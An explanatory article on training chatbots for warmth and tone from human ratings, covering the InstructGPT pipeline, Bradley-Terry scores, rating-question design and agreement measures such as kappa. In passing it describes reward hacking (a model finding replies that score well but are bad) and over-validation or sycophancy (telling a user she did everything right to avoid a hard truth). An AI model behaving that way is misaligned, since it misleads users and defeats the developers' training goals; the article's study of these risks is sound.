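# Using human rater agreement as a training target for tone, warmth and other subjective qualities

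## Why ratings stand in for a right answer

Chatbot developers train their models partly on the judgements of people called raters (many papers say "annotators" or "labellers"). They ask raters which of a model's replies is better, warmer or more interesting, then adjust the model to write more of what the raters preferred. Developers rely on raters most for qualities like tone, where no answer key exists.

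A user finds out that she missed the deadline for a grant application after two months of work. She tells a chatbot that she feels stupid and asks what to do. One reply tells her to email the programme officer tonight, ask about late submissions and attach the finished draft. Another first says that this is a miserable thing to discover after so much work and that careful people miss deadlines too, then gives the same advice. We could ask the user which reply has the better tone, though she might answer differently the next morning, or we could consult a style guide. Every authority on this question is a person or a document that records what some people thought.

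### What a machine can check

Arithmetic and code are different because they can be checked without asking for anyone's opinion. If a chatbot gives 398 as the product of 17 and 24, the user can find the mistake with a calculator. If a programmer asks for code that sorts a list, she can write a unit test, a short program that runs the code on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. She might write a bad test, but once it's written, it can run a million times without anyone having to judge the output.

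Developers use this in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In this variant, an automatic checker gives the reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind preference training, cites DeepSeek-R1 as a prominent example. According to the review, the difficulty with human raters is estimating a hidden quantity from noisy judgements. When a checker replaces them, the signal has little noise but passes may be rare, so the difficulty is finding a good answer at all. The review concludes that human feedback remains necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks.

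In *Lecture 8* of a course on training chatbots, Lambert gives "Which tone is kinder?" as an example of a question with no right answer, where developers use preferences instead. He adds that asking people to judge is practical because judging is far easier than writing, so someone who could not write a good answer can still pick the better of two.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a newer approach in which developers break quality down into a rubric, a list of separate criteria, and reward a reply for meeting them. For the grant applicant, one criterion might be that the reply acknowledges her disappointment before it gives advice, which is easier to grade than "good tone". This moves human judgement to an earlier stage but doesn't remove it. Somebody has to decide that acknowledgement belongs on the list, and somebody, or a model standing in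 for somebody, has to judge whether a given sentence acknowledges her disappointment or only mentions it as a formality.

### From prompts to a trained chatbot

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual pipeline in detail. The OpenAI team started from GPT-3, which could continue a text but often didn't follow instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, whom they chose with a screening test.

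1. The contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves.
2. For a set of 33,000 prompts, models produced several candidate replies each, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them at a time. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 comparisons, so one sitting yields a lot of data. These comparisons are the labels.
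3. The researchers trained a reward model on the labels. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, which is higher for the replies that contractors tended to prefer.
4. The chatbot then answered prompts from a third set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm shifted the chatbot towards higher scores. A penalty kept it close to its earlier behaviour, since a model that chases a score too hard can find replies that score well and are bad.

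No person reads the replies during the last step, so the raters' judgments of tone reach the chatbot only through the reward model's score.

The method worked, in the raters' judgment. They preferred the largest resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues noted that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and themselves. They also pointed out that the contractors had not written the customers' prompts and could misread what a customer wanted. This matters a good deal for tone, because a rater judging a reply about the missed deadline is not in the position of the person who missed it.

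### Turning comparisons into scores

The step from comparisons to a single number rests on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two replies A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B):

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is the logistic function, σ, of A's score minus B's. This function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A leads by one point, it is about 73%, and by two points, about 88%. Training starts from the raters' actual choices and looks for the scores that make those choices most probable.

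Only the difference enters the formula, so one could add 100 to every score and change nothing. A reply with a score of 3.2 is therefore not "3.2 warm" in any absolute sense. It beats some replies and loses to others. (Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by convention, so that their contractors' own answers averaged 0.)

The formula also gives the same result for a stable minority taste as for indecision. Suppose that 73 out of 100 raters pick the gentle reply to the grant applicant, and the other 27 firmly dislike being comforted by a machine. The gap between the two replies' scores is one point. The gap is also one point if all 100 raters waver, and each would pick the gentle reply on 73% of occasions.

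Lambert also worries that a single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theory, the classical justification for using a single number, assumes that preferences are consistent. People's actual preferences drift, depend on how the question was put, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Asking raters "which is warmer?" instead of "which is better?" narrows what the number measures, but how much depends on what raters take "warmer" to mean.

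### What "warmth" means

Psychologists have a fairly definite idea of what warmth is. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick argue in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* that people who meet a stranger have to determine first whether the stranger intends good or ill, and then whether the stranger can act on that intention. The first judgement is of warmth, or perceived intent, which includes friendliness, sincerity and trustworthiness. The second is of competence, or perceived ability. The research goes back to Solomon Asch, who in 1946 gave students lists of a person's traits that included either "warm" or "cold", and found that this one word changed their whole impression of the person. In the summary by Fiske and colleagues, an intelligent person seems wise if they are warm and sly if they are cold.

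Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, apply this definition to chatbots. They call a model warm to the degree that its outputs lead users to infer positive intent, so the model need not have any intentions or feelings. To make models warmer, the researchers trained them to use expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns, informal wording and validating language. A reply can contain all of these cues to warmth and still seem canned to the reader.

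Warmth and competence are separate ideas, but raters do not fully separate them. *Universal dimensions of social cognition* reports a modest halo effect for individuals, where people who rate someone highly on one dimension tend to do so on the other. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), researchers varied how warm and how competent a chatbot was. Going from the least to the most warm version raised perceived warmth by an estimated 2.83 points, and going from the least to the most competent version raised it by 0.86 points. So a warmth rating partly reflects how good the advice was.

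The word "warmth" also covers two different qualities. *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis* explains that some psychologists split warmth into morality (honesty, fairness, loyalty) and sociability (cooperating and forming connections). A reply that tells the grant applicant her weak draft is brilliant is sociable but dishonest, so two raters could give it opposite marks for warmth without either having misread it.

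Three neighbouring words need keeping apart from warmth:

- Tone is the manner of a reply as opposed to its content. Warmth is one thing a tone can convey; formality, bluntness and irony are others.
- Empathy concerns another person's feelings. *Empathy AI in healthcare* draws on a review of 43 definitions and distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is understanding what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is resonating with it. Compassion adds a motive to act.
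- Politeness, in the best-known linguistic theory, is the effort to soften affronts to a person's public self-image. The brisk reply to the grant applicant can be perfectly polite. A very warm one can be too familiar to count as polite in some offices.

### Reliability and validity

An oven thermometer that shows 200 degrees whenever the oven is at 180 is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent readings, but not valid, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. Buying four more from the same faulty batch would not help, because all five would show the same wrong temperature.

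High agreement among raters rules out some problems, such as careless clicking or a question that nobody understood, but it cannot by itself rule out a shared mistake. If five people from one recruitment pool all take long replies for caring ones, they will agree closely, but their labels will reflect length instead of care.

Fiske (2018), in *Stereotype Content*, writes that researchers measure warmth and competence reliably and validly, with converging results from surveys, laboratory work and other methods. Those findings concern how people see other people and social groups. They make it reasonable to try to measure warmth in a chatbot, but they do not show that a rater reading three sentences of text is measuring it.

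Agreement figures also need care because raters sometimes agree by chance. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but two people choosing between a pair of replies at random would agree half the time. A chance-corrected figure accounts for this, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 meaning perfect agreement. In *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (2022), crowd workers agreed 85.2% of the time on whether replies made sense, but the chance-corrected figure was only 0.41.

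### A short history

The systems in this history are old by 2026 standards, but their way of handling ratings is still used. Before preference training became standard, researchers building dialogue systems paid crowd workers to rate replies on named qualities. The team behind the chatbot Meena used two, sensibleness and specificity. Sensibleness alone was too easy to satisfy, since a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% on it.

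*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), a paper on Google's dialogue model of the same name, added "interestingness" to the qualities that raters judged. A reply was interesting if it was likely to catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or if it was unexpected, witty or insightful. Five crowd workers judged each reply, and it was labeled interesting if at least three said yes. A reply that only three workers found interesting therefore received the same label as one that all five did. The researchers trained LaMDA to predict these labels for its own candidate replies. Before answering, the model discarded the candidates it predicted to be unsafe, ranked the rest by a weighted sum in which sensibleness counted three times as much as specificity or interestingness, and sent the top-ranked one.

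Crowd workers rated LaMDA's replies as more interesting than replies written by other crowd workers. Thoppilan and colleagues warned that this was a weak baseline, since the workers who wrote the replies had not been paid to be interesting. They also acknowledged that they had not examined patterns of disagreement between raters and that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented in the pool. They thought politeness should be measured separately from safety, and that no single set of rules for appropriate conversation could apply everywhere.

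Preference training came from a different line of work. Researchers first used it in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, moved on to summaries and the style of short texts from 2019, and applied it to a general assistant with InstructGPT in 2022. For tone, this was a considerable change from LaMDA, whose raters had answered a question about a named quality. InstructGPT's raters ranked whole replies, and the closest of their extra labels to tone was a yes-or-no box for replies inappropriate in a customer assistant. Automatic checkers have since taken over much of the training for mathematics and code, but human comparison is still in use. Lambert notes that in 2026 Arena, which grew out of a public site for comparing chatbots, reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within some eight months of starting to sell such comparisons to businesses.

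### Evidence, or the standard itself?

Suppose 40 raters read the two replies to the grant applicant and 34 choose the gentler one. One way to interpret this result is as evidence that the gentler reply has the better tone. On this view, its tone is better for a reason that doesn't depend on the vote, perhaps because it suits a person in her state, and 34 raters noticed. Even a unanimous group could therefore be wrong, and one of the six dissenters here may have read her correctly.

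On the other view, the right tone is simply the one people respond well to, so once a suitable group agrees, there is nothing left to be wrong about. Ibrahim and colleagues' definition of warmth is close to this view, since it defines a warm reply by its effect on users. But "this reply is warm" and "this is the right tone for the woman who missed the deadline" are different claims, and a vote might settle only the first. Even for that claim, someone has to decide whose impressions count, and she is not one of the 40 raters.

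## Writing the rating question and choosing the raters

Before 40 raters can vote on the two replies to the grant applicant, someone has to write the question and choose the raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a paper on the theory of preference training, lists the decisions involved: how many raters to hire and with what qualifications, which criteria to give them, what form their answers take, and how to word the instructions. Developers make these decisions very differently, and their technical reports often don't explain why.

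### One overall question or several

The simplest question is "Which reply is better?" Raters can answer it with one click, and each decides how much tone should count against accuracy or length. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports that InstructGPT's raters also rated replies on twelve axes, all of them yes-or-no except an overall score from 1 to 7. Since 2023, most developers have trained their reward models on simple comparisons alone.

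If raters only choose which reply they prefer overall, their choices don't show why they preferred a gentle one. To train for warmth, a developer has to ask raters about warmth, and their answers depend a lot on how the question is worded.

The most detailed evidence on wording comes from Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), whose preprint *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* gives results for each question. The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They used 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which one party describes a personal problem and a human supporter responds. Each dataset had its own questions about empathy, 21 in all, with scales of three, five or seven points. Three communication experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and three language models from 2024 and 2025 answered the questions.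 Because all the supporters were human, the study shows how well raters can judge supportive writing by people, but not whether they judge a chatbot's writing the same way.

The experts agreed with one another at a median weighted kappa of 0.58. (Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and treats a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one.) They agreed most about behaviour they could point to in the text, such as whether the supporter tried to explore the other person's feelings (0.76) and how much practical advice the reply contained (0.77). They agreed much less when they had to guess whether the writer understood, as in rating whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's experience (0.29) or used paraphrase to demonstrate understanding (0.43).

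*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* compared a language model's ratings of therapists' remarks with human ones. Agreement was highest for interpretation, the quality on which Kumar's experts had done so badly, at 0.75 on a different reliability measure, and lowest for emotional reactions, at 0.60. The low figure in Kumar's study may therefore be due partly to how the question defined interpretation, and not only to the difficulty of rating understanding. Kumar and colleagues themselves blame definitions that weren't clear enough.

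Splitting warmth into more questions only helps if raters can tell the questions apart. One of the four sets contained nine, and six of these asked whether a reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen. Kumar and colleagues checked for overlap with the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in one question's scores that the scores on the other questions can predict. For eight of the nine questions, the factor was above 10, which means that the other scores predicted more than 90% of the variation, so a developer could drop several of these questions and lose very little information.

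Raters seem to agree more when the question asks about a distinct action. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts gave emotional-support replies one score for soothing and another for reframing the problem, and their kappas were 0.80 and 0.69 respectively. The samples were small, though, and the confidence interval for reframing ran from 0.39 to 0.85.

### "How warm is it?" or "Is this the right warmth here?"

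Most of Kumar's 21 questions ask how much of something is present, such as emotional support or validation. If a developer trains a chatbot on answers like these, more warmth always earns more reward, and the labels don't show when there is too much.

Matthew Groh, who co-wrote the study, calls this danger over-validation in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026). A chatbot might avoid a hard truth by assuring someone that they did everything right, or it might treat a feeling of worthlessness as proof that the system is broken. A rater asked how validating such a reply is should give it a high score, but the same rater could object to it if asked whether it suited the situation.

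But "Is this the right tone?" is harder to answer. Two raters who agree that a reply to the grant applicant is very warm may still disagree about whether she needs that warmth, because one imagines her in tears and the other imagines her annoyed and in a hurry. A bare "no" also doesn't tell the developer which way to adjust the tone. A scale of "too little", "about right" and "too much" fixes this second problem.

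Rating questions also differ in whose reaction they ask about. "Does the reply express concern?" is about the text, "Do you find it warm?" is about the rater, and "Would it make her feel cared for?" asks the rater to predict how a stranger would feel. Someone drafting a form can easily swap one for another by accident, and raters may not notice the swap either, since people often interpret even identical questions differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes this last point.

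Experiments outside chatbots suggest that the wording of a question can change people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare short stretches of play in a simple driving game. One stretch might collect more points while the other showed better decisions, so either could reasonably count as better. In one experiment, changing only the question moved people's choices towards the criterion the researchers had in mind, but the effect was significant only for some criteria in some settings. Teaching people the criterion worked more reliably within the same game. The effect disappeared when people had to apply what they had learned to a new game, possibly because the training had tired them out.

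A developer probably shouldn't expect one well-chosen word to replace instructions and practice for raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take the broader view that preference ratings are like survey answers, which depend on both the person answering and the form.

### Scores or comparisons

Raters can score one reply at a time or choose between two. Preference training mostly uses choices, on the belief that people compare replies more reliably than they score them.

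The belief has some support from judgements of beauty. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), researchers collected aesthetic judgements as both comparisons and single scores, then checked how closely each rater's ranking matched the group's. The correlations ran from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for single scores. Differences in how raters used the scale may explain the gap. One rater averaged 2.30 and another 3.65, and raters gave a 1 or a 5 anywhere from 10% to 81% of the time. A comparison removes the effect of these habits, because a rater's generosity doesn't matter if it applies equally to both items.

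Dsouza and Kovatchev tested the belief on chatbot replies and did not find the same advantage. They took 720 prompts, each with two candidate replies, from a preference dataset released by the AI company Anthropic, and gave 33 people on a graduate computer science course an hour's training. Each person scored single replies from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same replies in pairs, saying which was better and by how much. Two people judged every item.

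Raters agreed with each other about equally in both formats. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the single scores and 0.43 for the graded comparisons. When the researchers used each rater's single scores to work out which reply that rater favoured, agreement was 0.38, compared with 0.40 for direct choices.

When the same person judged the same pair of replies by scoring them and by comparing them directly, the two verdicts matched exactly only 60% of the time. In most of the remaining cases the person had a preference in one format and none in the other, but in about 12% they reversed their choice. Only about a quarter of the items that caused serious disagreement between raters in one format did so in the other. A developer who throws out "ambiguous" replies would therefore throw out mostly different ones after scoring than after comparisons.

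Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure related but different things. They asked raters to judge "quality" and deliberately left the term undefined, so some of the shifting may come from raters changing their minds about what it meant. A narrower question about warmth might get more consistent answers.

Comparisons suit a question like "Which reply expresses more concern?", which a generous rater and a strict one can answer the same way. But a comparison can't reveal that both replies are too cold or that both are cloying. To decide whether a reply expresses the right amount of concern, raters need to judge it on its own.

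### Reading a reply and hearing it

People increasingly talk to chatbots aloud, and developers often build training data for speech by running text conversations through a speech synthesiser. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, tested whether people's preferences stay the same after this conversion. They chose 100 exchanges, each with two candidate replies, from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. They randomly assigned American participants to read the replies or to hear them in a neutral synthetic voice. Participants in both groups rated replies on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect" that showed no numbers. After exclusions, 94 participants remained, and each reply had about nine ratings in each form.

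The readers' favourite and the listeners' favourite were the same reply for 53 of the 100 prompts. Tossing a coin would give about 50.

This sounds worse than it is, because many of the pairs were close. Two separate panels of readers would also disagree about some of them, so the right benchmark is below 100%, and agreement rose when the researchers counted only pairs with a clear winner. But noise doesn't seem to explain all of the disagreement. A statistical model that let the effect of speech vary from prompt to prompt fitted the ratings significantly better than one that didn't. Speech helped one reply in some exchanges and the other reply elsewhere, with no overall direction. The winner changed for 68% of the prompts that made sense only in light of the previous turn, compared with 35% of the others.

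Listeners also seemed to judge by somewhat different standards. Longer replies got higher ratings in both speech and text, but the increase was about 40% larger in text, perhaps because readers can see a reply's length at a glance. When participants explained their choices, listeners more often used words such as "user" and "help", while readers more often wrote about detail. This is weak evidence about motives, but it fits the idea that a spoken reply seems more like one person talking to another.

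The main experiment used a single neutral voice to isolate the effect of the medium, and none of the results compare a warm voice with a cold one. A chatbot that sounds sympathetic could therefore shift ratings further. A developer who wants a pleasant voice assistant would be wise to have raters listen to its responses.

The study also gives a rare estimate of how many raters a reply needs. Reliability here runs from 0 to 1 and describes how far ratings reflect differences between replies as opposed to differences between raters and chance. For one reader it was 0.24. The standard formula for the average of k raters is:

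R(k) = k × R(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × R(1))

Reliability rises from 0.24 with one reader to about 0.49 with three, 0.61 with five and 0.74 with nine, with each extra reader adding less than the one before. Broukhim and colleagues describe reliability as poor with one reader and close to good with nine. These figures are for ratings of overall quality, and a clearer question about one behaviour might need fewer readers.

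### The raters' own views or a written standard

If a rating form asks whether a reply is too warm, the developer can tell raters to go by their own feelings or give them a rule for what counts as too warm. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Descriptive annotation is a survey of what raters believe, so differences between them are welcome. In prescriptive annotation, raters set their own beliefs aside and apply one that the guidelines spell out.

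The researchers showed how much this matters using hate speech, another quality people disagree about. They randomly divided 60 UK crowdworkers into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed written criteria and ignore your own feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |
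| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition did not improve agreement. It covered posts that were abusive and aimed at a protected group but didn't explain what "abusive" meant, so people seem to have relied on their own views. A warmth question with a one-line definition ("warm means friendly and caring") could easily fail in the same way.

The experiment may overstate the usual gap, because Röttger and colleagues picked only posts on which earlier raters had disagreed. The raters who were given detailed criteria also agreed only on how to apply a standard that someone else had chosen. If a company's guidelines defined a warm reply as one that acknowledges feelings before giving advice, a rater who found the acknowledgement patronising would still mark the reply as warm, along with everyone else.

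This affects how to read an agreement figure. Under a written standard, disagreement means that either the raters misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines had a gap. When raters give their own views, disagreement may be the finding. Röttger and colleagues argue that agreement statistics then measure how subjective the task is and can't be used to judge the data or the raters. They are most critical of datasets with guidelines too loose to produce one standard and too few raters to survey opinion.

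Both approaches have legitimate uses for tone. A bank that wants its chatbot to sound the same to every customer needs a written standard, which has the added benefit that people outside the bank can read it and object to it. A developer who wants to learn what users like should ask raters for their opinions and choose those raters carefully, since ratings vary with raters' backgrounds. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large dataset of such opinions, collected from 3,603 people hired in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were told to go by their individual opinion instead of an external rubric.

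Crowdworkers may not read a long standard. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work by Aroyo and Welty to argue that people doing many small tasks tend not to, so detailed guidelines don't make them more reliable. Röttger's crowdworkers evidently did read their guidelines, or at least enough of them. They had more reason to learn the rules than a worker who rates three replies for a few pence, because they earned at least £16 an hour and labelled 200 posts each with the same criteria.

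### Three questions in place of one

Take a form that says: "Rate the warmth of this reply from 1 to 5." One rater might count kind phrases, another might imagine receiving the reply, and a third might mark it down because so much sympathy seems excessive for a missed deadline. All three have answered the question they saw. A developer could replace it with these:

1. Does the reply mention that the user is upset or disappointed? (No; in general terms; with reference to what happened to her.)
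2. How much concern for the user does the reply express? (None; some; a lot.)
3. For a user in this situation, is that amount of concern too little, about right or too much?

The question about disappointment is close to factual. The brisk reply to the grant applicant gets a "no", and the gentle one, which mentions the two months of work, gets the highest answer. If raters disagree on this question, the developer should look for an unclear instruction. The question about concern needs more judgement, but a few worked examples of "some" and "a lot" would help. Raters could also answer it by comparing two replies.

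The question about the right amount should ask for the rater's own view, unless the developer has a house style to enforce. Disagreement on this question is worth keeping. If 20 raters agree that the gentle reply expresses a lot of concern but divide evenly over whether it is too much, the developer knows that they perceive the reply the same way but want different things. The developer could not learn this from a single warmth score of 3.4.

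### Experts, crowdworkers and language models

Who should answer also depends on the question. Kumar's three experts were two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar whom one of them had trained, and all three co-wrote the study. They received only a brief overview of each set of questions, so they probably agreed less than they would have after the joint practice that is normal in communication research. For three of the four datasets, Kumar and colleagues used crowdworker ratings that the original researchers had already collected, with one to four workers per conversation and varying amounts of training.

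The researchers compared the crowd, and Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the median of the experts' scores. These are the weighted kappas for five of the 21 questions in the preprint's table:

| What the question asks about the reply | Experts with one another (median pair) | Experts with crowd | Experts with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it explore the person's feelings? | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
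| How much practical advice does it give? | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Does it express warmth, compassion or concern? | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Would it make the person feel cared for? | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| How far does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The preprint's results section gives the median agreement between crowd and experts as 0.33, which matches the table, but its discussion gives 0.20. Both figures are well below Gemini's median of 0.60.

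Crowdworkers also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that untrained raters credit a supporter for meaning well. In one conversation, the supporter remarked that we all wish things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as everybody's. One of four crowdworkers agreed, but the others thought the remark validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding.

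The question that names warmth is a striking exception to all this. It is the only one of the 21 on which the crowd's agreement with the experts passed 0.58, the experts' own median. The workers who answered it had received up to an hour of training with feedback on 100 practice ratings, and they had only three options to choose from. Training can't be the whole explanation, since the same workers did less well on whether a reply explored feelings. Perhaps expressed warmth is simply something most people can recognise. The result rests on 50 conversations with one crowdworker each, so it is encouraging but not much to build on. (The crowd's 0.70 is higher than the experts' 0.53 with one another, but this does not make crowdworkers better judges than experts. The median of three scores is steadier than any single expert's score, and therefore easier to match.)

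Other researchers have also found that language models are closer to expert or trained coders than crowdworkers are. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which uses texts from 14 papers, models agreed with human coders at an average of 0.33 on another chance-corrected measure, while crowdworkers agreed with those coders at 0.20. Neither figure is high. Groh explains in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that a model judge is only as reliable as the questions it answers, so models are less reliable when experts are inconsistent.

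That doesn't fully explain the last row of the table. Experts' agreement with one another on dismissed emotions was 0.49, but Gemini's agreement with them was only 0.17, and the other two models did no better. A developer who uses a model to rate tone could get good labels for kindness but poor ones for coldness, which is often what the developer most wants to catch.

### Asking the person who received the reply

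One part of Kumar's data makes it harder to keep using the experts as the reference and to see a crowdworker who disagrees with them as a bad rater. For six of the nine questions in one dataset, the people who had described their problems also rated how the reply made them feel. These questions covered feeling understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. The crowd's ratings matched the recipients' with a median kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the experts.

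Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowdworkers may have given similar scores because both wanted to seem appreciative, even if they had no shared sense of which replies were good. Recipients mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, and crowdworkers also score generously.

The explanation is plausible, partly because weighted kappa penalises the distance between scores. An expert who ranked the replies exactly as the recipient did but scored each one two points lower would lose a lot of agreement. Comparing only the rankings would test the explanation. If the experts ranked the replies much as the recipients did, the gap would come mostly from the experts' lower scores. If the crowd's rankings were still closer to the recipients', the crowd would know something about being comforted that the experts missed.

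Even if the scores are inflated, relying on experts is still a problem, because "Would this make her feel cared for?" is a question about her. Experts learn which techniques tend to help people, so they can judge well whether a reply uses them, but their training gives them no special access to how a particular person felt. Recipients have limits too. The grant applicant knows whether a reply comforted her, but she may be pleased to hear that missing the deadline was not her fault, and she is badly placed to notice if that is false.

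Developers rarely have recipients' ratings, because it is much easier to hire strangers to read old conversations. Broukhim and colleagues could compare the two, because the PRISM participants had rated the replies in their own chats. Outside raters who read the same replies gave them an average score within half a point of the users' average on the 100-point scale. Those who listened to the replies scored them about seven points higher than the users had. This suggests that outside readers are about as generous as users, but two groups can have the same average and still like different replies.

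## Measuring how far raters agree

Several measures of agreement compare raters' judgements of each reply. They can give very different numbers for the same ratings.

### Percentage agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer. With more than two raters, researchers usually calculate this share for every pair and take the average. The measure suits any question with a few fixed answers, but it suits rating scales less well because it treats a 4 and a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 and a 5.

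Percentages from different studies are hard to compare, because raters with fewer answers to choose from agree more often by luck. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment in preference training, reports that its researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time on four-way comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors. Guessing would produce 25% agreement in the first case and 50% in the second. The two groups therefore did about equally well relative to guessing, with the researchers covering 47% of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement (35 of 75 points) and the contractors 45% (22.6 of 50 points).

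### Cohen's kappa and the friendly dataset

Cohen's kappa makes the same kind of correction for two raters who sort the same items into categories:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa bases p_e on how often each rater used each answer, so it doesn't assume that people who guess use every answer equally often.

Suppose two raters each label two sets of 100 replies as warm or not warm. Nearly every reply in the first set is warm, and the second set is evenly mixed.

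| | Mostly warm set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "warm" | 80 | 43 |
| Both say "not warm" | 5 | 42 |
| Only the first says "warm" | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second says "warm" | 7 | 7 |
| Agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 78% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |

In the mostly warm set, the first rater said "warm" 88 times and the second 87 times. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have said "warm" on 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.7656 of the replies and "not warm" on 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.0156, so chance agreement is 0.7812. The raters' actual agreement was just under 7 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 22 or so. In the mixed set, it was 35 points above chance, out of a possible 50.

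The raters disagreed on 15 replies in each set, but kappa is lower for the mostly warm set because they agreed less often on the rarer label, "not warm". When one rater calls a reply in that set "not warm", the other agrees only about 40% of the time, compared with about 85% in the mixed set.

A developer whose chatbot is nearly always friendly will collect data like the mostly warm set. The few cold replies matter most because they show what the model should avoid, but their labels are the least trustworthy. The overall percentage agreement doesn't show this. In an extreme case, one rater might call all 200 replies in a set warm while the other calls 199 of them warm. They would agree 99.5% of the time, but kappa would be 0. If the second rater also called the last reply warm, kappa would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

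However, a low kappa on mostly warm replies doesn't prove that the raters are bad. So few of the replies are cold that a couple of judgements can change kappa a lot. If the raters had agreed that two of the disputed replies were not warm, kappa would have risen from 0.31 to 0.44 in the mostly warm set, but only from 0.70 to 0.74 in the mixed set.

*Graph2Counsel* (2026), a study in which experts judged synthetic counselling sessions, dealt with this problem by changing the measure. It reported a chance-corrected figure for most qualities. For safety, it reported only that the experts agreed on 91% of sessions, because unsafe sessions were too rare for the corrected figure to be reliable. That was reasonable, but a reader can't tell from the 91% whether the experts agreed about any of the unsafe sessions.

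Raters can also agree well about a rare label. In one of the 14 sets of texts that *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* re-examined, raters looking for negative campaigning agreed 98.7% of the time, and their agreement was still 0.869 after correcting for chance. If there were only two labels, those figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement, so the raters must have mostly recognised the same few texts.

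When most replies in the data are friendly, a developer has several options. The easiest is to publish the four counts from the table, so that readers can work out the agreement for each label. Another is to add more cold replies to the sample, though kappa then measures agreement on that sample and not on the chatbot's ordinary output. A third is to ask raters which of two replies is friendlier. If the two replies appear in random order, raters choose each position about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is close to 2a − 1, where a is the share of comparisons on which two raters agree. Raters may still find it hard to choose between two equally friendly replies, which lowers agreement.

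### Scales, missing ratings and larger panels

For scores such as warmth from 1 to 5, researchers can use weighted kappa, as Kumar and colleagues did for their experts:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij o_ij) / (Σ w_ij e_ij)

For each pair of scores i and j, o_ij is the share of replies that the first rater scored i and the second scored j, e_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the penalty for the gap between i and j. The usual penalty is the square of the gap, so a difference of four points is penalized 16 times as much as a difference of one.

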